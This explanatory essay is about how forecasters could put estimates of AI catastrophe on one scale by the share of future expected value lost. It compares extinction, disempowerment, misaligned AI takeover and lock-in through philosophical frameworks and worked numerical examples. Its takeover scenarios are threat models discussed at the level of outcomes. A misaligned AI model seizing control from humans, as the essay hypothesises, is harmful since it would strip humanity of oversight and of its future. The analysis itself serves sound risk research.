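# Measuring AI catastrophe by the share of future value lost

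## What does it mean to measure an AI catastrophe by the future value it destroys?

Researchers, company executives and survey respondents usually state the danger from advanced AI as a probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), but they do not all mean the same catastrophe. Some mean the death of every human. Others mean a world in which humans live on under AI systems they can no longer remove, or under a dictatorship that AI has made permanent. One proposal for putting these estimates on a single scale is to ask what share of the future's expected value each outcome would destroy. An outcome that leaves nothing worth having scores 100 per cent, one that leaves the future half as good as it would have been scores 50 per cent, and the forecaster multiplies each score by the outcome's probability. Philosophers developed this idea for existential risks in general, and a few forecasters, including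 Paul Christiano, formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, have stated AI risk this way.

People might want such a scale because public warnings about AI describe different outcomes, as they did in September 2026. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the possibility of human extinction, and his post set off a surge of attention to AI risk, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote more loosely of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Christiano warned of a "catastrophic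 and irreversible loss of control" and added that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists other figures that were already in circulation. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10 to 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Amodei may not be the most worried of the three, even though his figure is the highest, because things going really badly presumably includes extinction and much else. His 25 per cent is compatible with an extinction figure of 2 per cent or of 20. Hubinger's figure also applies only to a ten-year period, whereas Axios gives no time limit for Hinton's.

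Each of these people has chosen a different endpoint, the outcome whose probability an estimate gives, and that choice can change the number a lot. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put 5 per cent on AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the figure was 10 per cent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. The gap can be even wider between one person's own estimates. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over the world, literal human extinction would follow about 25 per cent of the time. Somebody who shares that guess and puts takeover at 40 per cent must put extinction by way of takeover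 at 10 per cent. If the two numbers were reported separately, they would look like the views of two people who disagree.

### The outcomes that estimates count

Human extinction needs a more precise definition than "the end of humanity." In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts humans as extinct only if every human in this universe dies as a result of the takeover within 300 years of it. People who chose, with full information, to turn themselves into something very unlike humans would not count as extinct.

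Disempowerment is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose control over how the future goes. It can happen without violence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which treats existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints", gives gradual disempowerment its own probability branch because no acute disaster has to come first. A forecaster who adds up the chances of engineered pandemics, wars and rogue machines could leave it out.

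In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims come to govern the world, with or without human deaths. A takeover also counts as disempowerment if it spares people, or as extinction if it kills everyone. Authors define the term differently. Greenblatt excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deal. If people sold control piece by piece in this way, the result would not be a takeover in his sense, though it might well be disempowerment.

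The common phrase "loss of control" is broader and vaguer than any of these. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a strict form, where the harm is irreversible and the main example is extinction, from bounded forms that people could still contain. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", and the *Playbook* points out that this definition, taken literally, also covers a world where nobody is left to regain it.

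Lock-in is a point after which some feature of civilisation, such as its ruling values, is very unlikely to change. It doesn't require misaligned AI. A human dictator with obedient AI systems could cause it, and an estimate of AI takeover risk would not include that case. Lock-in is also not necessarily bad, since a civilisation could lock in something good. AI succession means that AI systems replace humans as the main holders of power and the main inhabitants of the future, whether they seize that place or humans give it to them. People disagree about its probability, and even more about whether it would be a loss.

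### From extinction to expected value

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, before anyone knows which will occur. Suppose a civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 100 units, a 30 per cent chance of one worth 40, and a 20 per cent chance of one worth nothing. The expected value of its future is 50 + 12 + 0, or 62 units. If an event rules out the best future and shifts its probability to the worst, expected value falls to 12 units, a loss of about 81 per cent, even if nobody has died yet.

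The standard argument for counting lost future value rather than just deaths comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, builds on it. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is much larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was in fact the greater one by far, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would prevent all the history that could still happen. Bostrom roughly estimates that if the Earth sustained a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lived about a century, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives, not counting any settlement of space.

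Bostrom acknowledges that this arithmetic assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it does not matter when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. These assumptions are close to the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Someone who rejects them can still ask what share of future value a catastrophe destroys, but will often get a different answer.

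The expected-value definition of existential catastrophe followed two earlier definitions, and *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) explains what was wrong with each. The simplest defines an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like how clear this is, and advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever that is all they mean. Their Example A shows what the definition misses. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades, and everyone dies. The extinction definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, even though little value was left to lose by then. Most of the damage happened thousands of years earlier, when the regime took hold.

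Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". This definition correctly dates the catastrophe in Example A to the regime's arrival, because that is when the regime destroys that potential. Besides extinction, Bostrom's scheme includes a humanity that never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature), one that reaches it in a dismally flawed form, and one that reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them.

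In this definition, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, and Bostrom says that the change of our species into something else need not be a catastrophe. Read literally, the term also covers AI systems built on Earth. If such systems killed every human and went on to thrive, humanity in this sense would not be extinct, and the event would count as an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed humanity's potential. Bostrom also counts every premature extinction of humanity, in this broad sense, as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would judge fairly benign, so his definition does not purely measure value lost.

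Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe with their Example B, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. It seems wrong to deny that this is an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to prevent this regime as to prevent an inescapable one. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity does escape, since the destruction of its potential then turns out not to have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the trouble is that potential comes in degrees, while Bostrom's wording treats it as something a civilisation either has or has lost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same kind of regime, one that a revolution could in principle still overthrow, under which humanity keeps its "potential" but has lost most of its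 expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". We can apply this definition to Example B with invented numbers. If the future is worth 100 units without the regime and nothing under it, and the chance of a full escape is 5 per cent, then the regime's arrival reduces expected value from 100 to 5. Its arrival is therefore an existential catastrophe, whatever happens later. If the last route of escape then closes, expected value falls from 5 to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord count as another existential catastrophe.

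A percentage of lost value means little unless we know which future counts as 100 per cent. The regime's arrival destroyed 95 units, which was 95 per cent of the value then in prospect. The closing of the escape route destroyed only 5 units, but that was 100 per cent of what remained.

The definition also depends heavily on what "expected value" means. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, which leaves the content open. They use "expected" in the sense of objective probabilities, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the probabilities that an idealised observer would hold on the evidence available at the time. Expected value can also depend largely on an unlikely outcome. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of a future worth 100 units and a 1 per cent chance of one worth 10,000. The expected value is 199, and an event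 that replaces the unlikely, better future with the ordinary one cuts it to 100, almost in half, though most people would have noticed no change in their prospects. Some will find it absurd to call that a catastrophe, while those who worry about existential risk because the future could be astronomically large will reply that this is exactly the sort of loss they had in mind.

Expected value can also rise sharply. If humanity escapes the regime in Example B, expected value rises from 5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

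### A threshold and a measure

Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to settle which events count as existential catastrophes. The share of value lost can serve as a threshold for this purpose, so that an event qualifies if the share is above some level. The level is a matter of choice, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers either 50 or 90 per cent reasonable. A threshold suits a rule such as Bostrom's "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

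Defining existential catastrophe by a threshold makes estimates hard to compare. If the threshold is a loss of 50 per cent of expected value, an event that destroys 49 per cent is not counted, while one that destroys 51 per cent counts the same as one that destroys everything. A reported 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of anywhere from just over 10 per cent to 20 per cent of future value, excluding losses below the threshold.

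The alternative is to drop the cutoff and report the share of future value lost as a continuous measure. Small permanent losses then count in proportion to their size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources. That would not end the future, but a continuous measure would still count it, as a loss of about 1 per cent if value is proportional to resources. Of the two uses of the share, this is the one that could make estimates with different endpoints comparable.

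The calculation is short. For outcomes that exclude each other,

expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × share of value it destroys) + (probability of outcome 2 × share of value it destroys) + …

A 10 per cent chance of losing all future value is an expected loss of 10 per cent (0.10 × 1.00), and so is a 20 per cent chance of losing half of it (0.20 × 0.50). The two prospects are equally bad by this measure, although the second is twice as likely to go wrong and only the first could end in total loss.

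The condition that outcomes exclude each other is easy to break, because takeover and extinction overlap. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of takeover at 20 per cent and thinks a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. Suppose also that extinction destroys all future value and a takeover with survivors destroys 60 per cent of it. The forecaster has to split the 20 per cent into 5 per cent for takeover with extinction and 15 per cent for takeover without it. The expected loss is then 5 + 9 = 14 per cent. Entering extinction at 5 per cent and takeover at 20 per cent as separate outcomes gives 5 + 12 = 17 per cent, because the takeovers that end in extinction are counted twice.

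If extinction destroys all value, Hubinger's estimate adds more than 10 percentage points to this sum over the decade, and any loss he expects in worlds where humans survive without control would add more. Amodei's 25 per cent can't be included until someone decides how much value is lost when things go "really, really badly". If the average loss were 90 per cent, his estimate would add 22.5 points, more than twice Hubinger's minimum. If it were 30 per cent, his estimate would add 7.5 points, less than Hubinger's minimum.

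## Lost compared with what?

A forecaster who says that an AI takeover would destroy 60 per cent of the future's value must have chosen one future to count as 0 per cent and another to count as 100 per cent. The forecaster also needs a way to separate the takeover's effects from what would have happened anyway. None of these choices is obvious, and each can change the percentage a lot. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses several of them in her 2024 paper on existential catastrophe in *The Monist*.

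Measuring the loss against zero is awkward because the zero point for value is arbitrary, as it is for temperature on the Celsius scale. Suppose an evaluator scores the future as it now stands at 300 points and the future after a takeover at 240. The takeover seems to destroy a fifth of the value, 60 points out of 300. Another evaluator has the same preferences but adds 700 to every score, so for her the same takeover destroys 60 points out of 1,000. Greaves avoids the problem by defining the value of humanity's future as how much better it is than a future in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. If the first evaluator gives immediate extinction 200 points, the future is worth 100 points, and the takeover destroys 60 per cent of it. The second evaluator gives extinction 900 points and also gets 60 per cent.

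Greaves defines "humanity" almost as broadly as Bostrom does, adding only that the life must be sentient, so the zero is a world that has lost more than its humans. She counts humanity's effects on other creatures in the value of its future, but leaves out whatever would happen with or without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. The method also assumes that extinction would be very bad, so people whose moral views imply otherwise would need a different zero.

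### Before and after the fact

A catastrophe could be defined as an event that turns out to destroy most of the future's value, or as one that destroys most of its expected value. Greaves thinks either definition could work, but they can classify the same event differently. In Example B, humanity has only a slight chance of escaping the regime, so the regime's arrival destroys most of the future's expected value. The actual loss is nearly all of the value if humanity never escapes and rather little if it does, and nobody alive when the regime arrives could be sure which it will be.

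Judging after the fact can also make an ordinary act count as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes the timing of that person's day, and through a long chain of effects it changes which people are born. If this chain leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not a reason to reject the approach, since refusing to help was just as likely to end that way, and so nobody has a reason to stop helping people across roads. Requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the deaths were part of the Boxing Day tsunami, would avoid this result but would also exclude extinction and permanent tyranny, the cases the term is meant to cover. Most of their harm occurs over the future that follows.

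An estimate published before the event has to be about prospects, so expected value is the natural choice for comparing forecasts. But expected value depends on whose probabilities are used. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their definition online in 2015, commenters objected that if the probabilities describe what people know, then going from thinking a comet strike unlikely to thinking it nearly certain is itself a catastrophe. People could avoid that catastrophe by not looking for comets. The reply was that Cotton-Barratt and Ord had specified objective probabilities to rule this out. Readers who disliked the word "objective" could imagine an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

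Greaves works mainly with evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim, whether or not the person has worked this out. This excludes changes in mood, since a bad day could make somebody gloomy about humanity without harming humanity. The comet objection still applies, because evidence changes too. Tracking a person's probabilities over time also fails badly for extinction, which leaves nobody whose evidence could get worse. So Greaves starts from the probabilities that held before the event and asks how they should shift on the supposition that it happens. She considers two ways of making that shift, which can give different answers about how much value the event destroys.

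### An event as news and as a cause

Conditioning is the ordinary way to update on news. The evaluator discards every possibility in which the event does not happen and scales up the rest. An event C then counts as an existential catastrophe if learning of it lowers expected value by more than a large fraction, α, of the drop that would follow from learning of immediate painless extinction, X. In symbols,

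E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where E[V] is the expected value of the future and E[V | C] is its expected value given C. Here α is Greaves's threshold of 50 or 90 per cent. A forecaster who wants the continuous measure can drop it and divide the left side by the bracket on the right. For the takeover scored at 240 points, that is (300 − 240) / (300 − 200), or 60 per cent.

Greaves uses a case she calls Secret lock-in to test conditioning. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everybody. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Then the rest of humanity finds out. It seems clear that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that the discovery only told people about it. But the discovery is itself an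 existential catastrophe by the conditioning test.

For example, suppose that before the discovery people's evidence implies a 10 per cent chance of lock-in, and that the future is worth 100 units if the regime can fall and nothing if it can't. The expected value is then 90 units. Conditioning on the discovery raises the probability of lock-in almost to 1, so the expected value falls almost to zero and the discovery appears to destroy nearly all of the future's value.

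Greaves doesn't think this verdict would lead anyone to waste resources, because people could hardly make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. Still, she would rather call the discovery evidence of a catastrophe than a catastrophe, and imaging allows her to. Imaging on an event means asking what would follow if it happened, while holding fixed everything it does not cause. The probability of each possible world in which the event does not happen moves to the worlds that might have resulted if it had. Finding evidence of lock-in does not cause lock-in, so the probability of worlds without lock-in moves to other worlds without lock-in, where people have come across misleading evidence. The chance of lock-in stays at 10 per cent and expected value stays at 90 units, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

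Decision theorists know the distinction from Newcomb's problem, where taking only one of two boxes is good evidence that it contains a fortune but does not cause the money to be there. The causal version of the definition of catastrophe keeps the form of the inequality but replaces E[V | C] with expected value after imaging on C, and E[V | X] with expected value after imaging on X.

This matters for AI because a takeover would be evidence about the state of the world as well as a cause of harm. A world that loses control of its AI systems was probably not careful or well coordinated, and its future may have been poor even without the takeover. We can adapt an example that MacAskill (2025) wrote with the economist Philip Trammell in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought. In the adapted version, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it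 avoids catastrophe, a well-run world achieves 19 per cent of the value of the best future it could feasibly have, and a badly run one achieves 1 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent in the well-run world and 38 per cent in the badly run one, an average of 20 per cent. Somebody who learns that the catastrophe is coming should therefore be 95 per cent sure that the world is badly run.

In the original example, the catastrophe leaves a future worth close to nothing. Suppose instead that it is a takeover that halves the value of whichever world it strikes. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100 points, expected value before the takeover is about 9.8 points. Conditioning on the takeover lowers it to just under 1 point, a loss of 90 per cent, while imaging lowers it to 5 points, a loss of 49 per cent. The loss is larger under conditioning because the takeover, besides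 halving the value, is evidence that we were probably living in the badly run world all along.

A takeover could also be good news, as evidence that the future had more to offer. Nobody knows how much capability the best possible algorithms could get out of a given amount of computation. MacAskill and Trammell point out that if the answer is a great deal, AI may become dangerous more suddenly, but the same computation could eventually produce more of whatever is valuable. If the two risks in the example are swapped, so that the 19 per cent world faces the 38 per cent risk, conditioning on the takeover raises expected value from about 8.2 points to about 9.1, even though the takeover halves the value of every world where it happens. MacAskill and Trammell think the bad news outweighs the good, but they call this debatable.

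Imaging is the better choice for anyone who wants to know how much value a takeover would destroy, because conditioning can count a purely destructive event as a gain. But people may not answer the question they are meant to. Asked "How good will the future be if AI takes over?", a forecaster may picture the sort of world in which takeovers happen, which is conditioning. The imaging question is clumsier: how much worse would a takeover make the future than it would otherwise have been in the same world?

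### Objective chances and "potential"

Greaves also sets out an alternative that needs neither conditioning nor imaging. It uses objective chances to calculate the expected value of the future at each date. An existential catastrophe happens between two dates if that expected value falls by more than a fraction α of its level at the earlier date. The objective chance that a dictatorship is permanent can be close to 1 even when nobody has any evidence of it. In Secret lock-in, expected value therefore falls when the dictators take over, and the discovery doesn't lower it further because the chance of recovery was already at its lowest.

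Greaves takes these chances from our ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, because they cannot come from fundamental physics. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens had a physical chance of 1 all along, so no event ever changes expected value. In the large-scale sense, a fair coin has an even chance of heads whatever the physics, and President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many levels of description above physics, from chemistry to political science, and it is unclear which should count. This problem would arise immediately with AI. The chance of takeover might be near 0 or near 1 under a description detailed enough to include the goals of a system already in training, but 20 per cent under a description in terms of companies and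 governments.

Greaves prefers evidential probabilities with imaging, largely to avoid this complication, though she admits that her choice has its own difficulty. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everybody has known it since. In 2023 the evidence includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and the takeover appears to have destroyed no value. The obvious fix is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover. Readers who find that unsatisfying might reasonably use objective chances instead.

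All of this concerns expected value, whereas Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's *potential*. Greaves argues that the word adds nothing. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it hardly ever falls, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity. The regime in Example B would not reduce potential in this sense either, since the best future would still be possible. Another reading takes potential to be the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action, but the main worry is that humanity won't follow it. Greaves concludes that the only reading that works makes potential the same thing as expected value, and that "expected value" is the less confusing term.

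Greaves's own preferred definition adds the word "permanent". She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, and more than anyone expects to live after 2200. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life is back to normal by 2200. This could lower expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves would exclude this case to keep attention on realistic ones, where the damage lasts for the whole future. Someone who is measuring lost value, rather than deciding which events count as catastrophes, has no such reason to exclude it.

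### From extinction to the best feasible future

Greaves's fraction is a share of the future's current expected value, so an optimist and a pessimist who report the same fraction may have very different amounts of value in mind. *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, instead uses a scale on which extinction with no morally valuable successor scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future could conceivably score above 1, and some futures would score below 0 because they would be worse than extinction.

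We can value any other future F by comparing it with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The value of F is the *p* at which the lottery is exactly as good as having F for certain.

In what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, and animals barely suffer. If, on your moral view, this future is exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future with a 20 per cent chance of extinction, it scores 0.8. An event that replaced the best feasible future with common-sense utopia would then lower the score from 1 to 0.8, a loss of 20 per cent.

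The score of 0.8 comes from an illustrative table in the essay, for views on which there is a limit to how good things can get. The same table gives common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001 on a view without such a limit. Such a view might value a civilisation in proportion to the resources it puts to good use across billions of galaxies. Someone who held it would consider common-sense utopia exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On this view, an event that replaced the best feasible future with common-sense utopia would lose 99.99 per cent of the value on the scale.

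Most people would recoil from the second lottery, and many from the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the gamble is meant to rank how good the prospects are, not to settle what anyone may do. You could think the lottery is the better prospect and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on behalf of everyone else. The method also requires a moral view that can compare any two prospects, and whose comparisons satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. If someone thinks the value of a long, peaceful, purely human future can't be compared with that of a vast civilisation of digital minds, there may be no *p* to find.

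The 99.99th percentile again depends on whose probabilities are used. In the *Supplement* to the series, MacAskill and Trammell place the best feasible future at that percentile of "your probability distribution", so every reader could have a different value for 1. *No Easy Eutopia* uses the probabilities of somebody much better informed than we are, though still ignorant of how chaotic processes will turn out. It does so because a benchmark tied to one's current beliefs would change whenever those beliefs did. Suppose a forecaster thinks the best feasible future is worth 100 units and expects 10. She then learns that settling other star systems is much harder than she thought, and lowers the figures to 40 and 8. Her score for the future doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, even though the news is bad. If she had kept the old benchmark, her score would have fallen from 10 to 8 per cent, which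 is the sensible result.

If aliens would otherwise have made good use of some of the resources within our reach, then AI systems that spread through space and fill it with worthless structures would score below extinction, the zero point. To keep their argument simple, MacAskill and Trammell suggest moving the zero in that case to the takeover itself. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, likewise measures expected value from a guaranteed existential catastrophe, which can include takeovers that humans survive. This makes little difference if such outcomes are worth next to nothing. But if the future without a takeover scores 0.10 and a takeover with survivors scores 0.02, the takeover destroys 80 per cent of the future's value when measured from extinction, and 100 per cent, by definition, when measured from the takeover.

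Such a high upper benchmark also makes good futures look worthless. The *Supplement* treats any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as "near-0", and uses this band to define existential catastrophe. Common-sense utopia, at 0.0001, falls well inside the band. So on the view without a limit, being stuck forever in a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people would count as an existential catastrophe. Moorhouse worries about the "missing mood" here. In an online *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he points out that a future could score close to zero on this scale and still be far better than the world today, with real joy and freedom.

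### One risk and three percentages

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction this century, and that the future is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one if humanity survives. These figures are close to MacAskill's views. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, expected value is now 0.80 × 10, or 8 points. Removing the risk would raise it to 10 points, a gain of 2. The loss from the risk is therefore 20 per cent when measured against expected value without the risk, and 2 per cent when measured against the best feasible future.

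| What counts as 100 per cent | Worth | Cost of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The best feasible future | 100 points | 2% |
| Expected value with the risk removed | 10 points | 20% |
| Expected value now | 8 points | 25% |

All three figures are correct, so a report that AI risk removes 20 per cent of future value could describe a loss ten times as large as a report that it removes 2 per cent, or the same loss. If the forecaster decides that a surviving future would be worth 50 per cent of the best feasible one, the 2 per cent becomes 10, while the 20 and the 25 do not change. A forecaster who measures loss against the best feasible future is therefore partly reporting how well she thinks things would go without a catastrophe. If she is pessimistic enough about that, she will report a very small loss even from certain extinction.

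A 20 per cent existential risk lowers expected value by 20 per cent of what it would be without the risk, which is 25 per cent of what it is now. The two percentages are easy to confuse. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the most anyone could do about a 20 per cent existential risk is to multiply expected value by 1.2. The correct figure is 1.25, because removing the risk raises expected value from 80 per cent of what it could be to 100 per cent. The error matters little at that level of risk, but the gap grows quickly as the risk rises. With a 50 per cent risk of extinction, the loss is 50 per cent of expected value without the risk and 100 per cent of expected value now. With an 80 per cent risk, the figures are 80 and 400 per cent.

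The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the takeover that halves the value of every world. Imaging gave a loss of 49 per cent rather than 50 because the chance of the takeover had already lowered expected value before it happened. When the two risks were swapped, so that the more valuable world was the one in danger, this reduction was larger, and imaging would give a loss of only 39 per cent. Comparing a world with the takeover to the same world without it gives 50 per cent in both cases. Expected value with the risks removed is therefore the more convenient benchmark for adding up the damage from several outcomes, because it doesn't shrink as the forecaster becomes more worried and no risk of extinction can remove more than 100 per cent of it.

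### Averaging the fractions or the value

Even when people agree on the zero and the benchmark, the share of value lost can mean either the *expected fraction lost* or the *fraction of expected value lost*. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one worth 100 units and the other worth 1, and an event that would destroy only the second. We would lose nothing in the first world and everything in the second, so the expected fraction lost is 50 per cent. But expected value falls only from 50.5 units to 50, so the fraction of expected value lost is about 1 per cent. If the event destroyed only the 100-unit world instead, the expected fraction lost would still be 50 per cent, but the fraction of expected value lost would be about 99 per cent.

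A forecaster who wants the fraction of expected value lost can easily calculate the expected fraction lost instead, by multiplying probabilities by shares as in the formula for expected loss. The two are equal if the outcome is equally likely in valuable and poor worlds. With AI there is good reason to doubt that it is, as the example of the well-run and badly run worlds shows. In the original version, the badly run world faces the higher risk, the overall chance of takeover is 20 per cent, and a takeover destroys half the value of either world. Multiplying gives an expected loss of 10 per cent. But most of those takeovers happen in the badly run world, which is worth only 1 point, so the fraction of expected value lost is smaller.

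The remedy is to add up losses in points and divide once, at the end. There is a 1 per cent chance that the world is well run and suffers a takeover, which loses 9.5 points, and a 19 per cent chance that it is badly run and suffers one, which loses 0.5. Each contributes 0.095 points to the expected loss, for a total of 0.19. Without the risk, expected value would be 10 points, so the risk of takeover reduces it by 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of what the multiplication suggested. Multiplying the 20 per cent chance of takeover by the 90 per cent loss that conditioning gave would have been even further off, at 18 per cent.

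Some people may prefer the expected fraction. It stops one speculative, enormously valuable world from dominating the calculation, and it fits the idea that humanity should make the most of whatever future it turns out to have. But it leads to odd priorities for anyone who cares about how much value there is. Suppose that, in the earlier example of worlds worth 100 units and 1, we could prevent only one of two events. One would destroy all of the small world's value, and the other would destroy 90 per cent of the large world's. The expected fractions lost are 50 and 45 per cent, so by this measure we would protect the small world, saving half a unit of expected value and losing 45 units.

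## Where do extinction, loss of human control and permanent bad rule fall on the scale?

An outcome's place on the scale depends on its retained value, which is the share of the benchmark's value that is not lost. In the examples so far, extinction retained nothing and a takeover with survivors retained 40 or 50 per cent, but those numbers were invented and nobody knows the real ones. We can still work out what each number depends on, and for some outcomes that is enough to show that the usual ranking, which treats extinction as the worst outcome, may be wrong.

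### Extinction and whoever comes next

Extinction scores zero only if no morally valuable successor follows, and one might follow human extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more than 50 per cent likely that another species would develop high intelligence, a culture that builds on itself, and technology. This could happen over the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth became uninhabitable. If no such species arose, or if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

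Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that our region stays empty and a 75 per cent chance that somebody fills it. If the replacements would on average be as good as us, human extinction destroys only 25 per cent of the expected value. Preventing extinction is then worth 75 per cent less than it would be if nobody could replace us, which is the figure MacAskill suggests.

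This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal quality. MacAskill suspects that most readers expect the replacements to be worse, but he assumes equal quality on behalf of a sceptic who thinks we can't predict anything about the far future. Extinction destroys 62.5 per cent of the value if the replacements would be half as good as us, and none if they would be a third better. The calculation also counts no loss from a delay of perhaps hundreds of millions of years.

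The cause of extinction matters too. MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's habitability, and if no other species could arise here, the retained value falls from 75 per cent to 50. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* gives a different reason why the cause matters. Someone who thinks wild animal suffering makes the world bad overall, and will continue to do so, could see the end of all life as an improvement. But human extinction that left nature intact would be a loss if only humans could ever end that suffering.

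A post on LessWrong, *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, reaches the same 75 per cent by a different method. It estimates that alien civilisations would recover at least 84 per cent of the resources humanity would have used, and guesses that they would get about 90 per cent as much value from them. This is weak confirmation, because the post calls the 90 per cent speculative, and the 84 per cent depends on evidential decision theory, which treats our own choices as evidence about what others like us will do. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, however, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a civilisation of non-human animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI might well make worse use of space than our descendants would.

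### When a takeover is worse than extinction

MacAskill thinks that an AI civilisation that had wiped out humanity would plausibly keep aliens from settling our region of space. In the illustrative table below, humanity's future without a catastrophe is worth 100 points, and any other civilisation that replaced ours would be as good. The AI civilisation is assumed to keep aliens out and to create nothing of value itself.

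| Outcome | Value left | Loss against the whole | Loss against Greaves's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Humans die out and others may replace them | 75 | 25% | 100% |
| Valueless AI takes over and keeps others out | 0 | 100% | 400% |

The last column divides each loss by the loss from immediate, painless extinction, as Greaves does. Extinction loses only 25 points here, because replacements would probably supply the other 75. The takeover loses all 100 points, four times as much.

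Besides equal quality, the illustration assumes that the AI civilisation takes the whole region, never lets anybody else in, and is worth exactly nothing. Many people dispute the last assumption. The illustration also takes "extinction" to mean the extinction of humans alone. If extinction in Greaves's broader sense also rules out a later species from Earth, only the aliens are left to replace us. Extinction then leaves 50 points, and the 400 per cent becomes 200 per cent.

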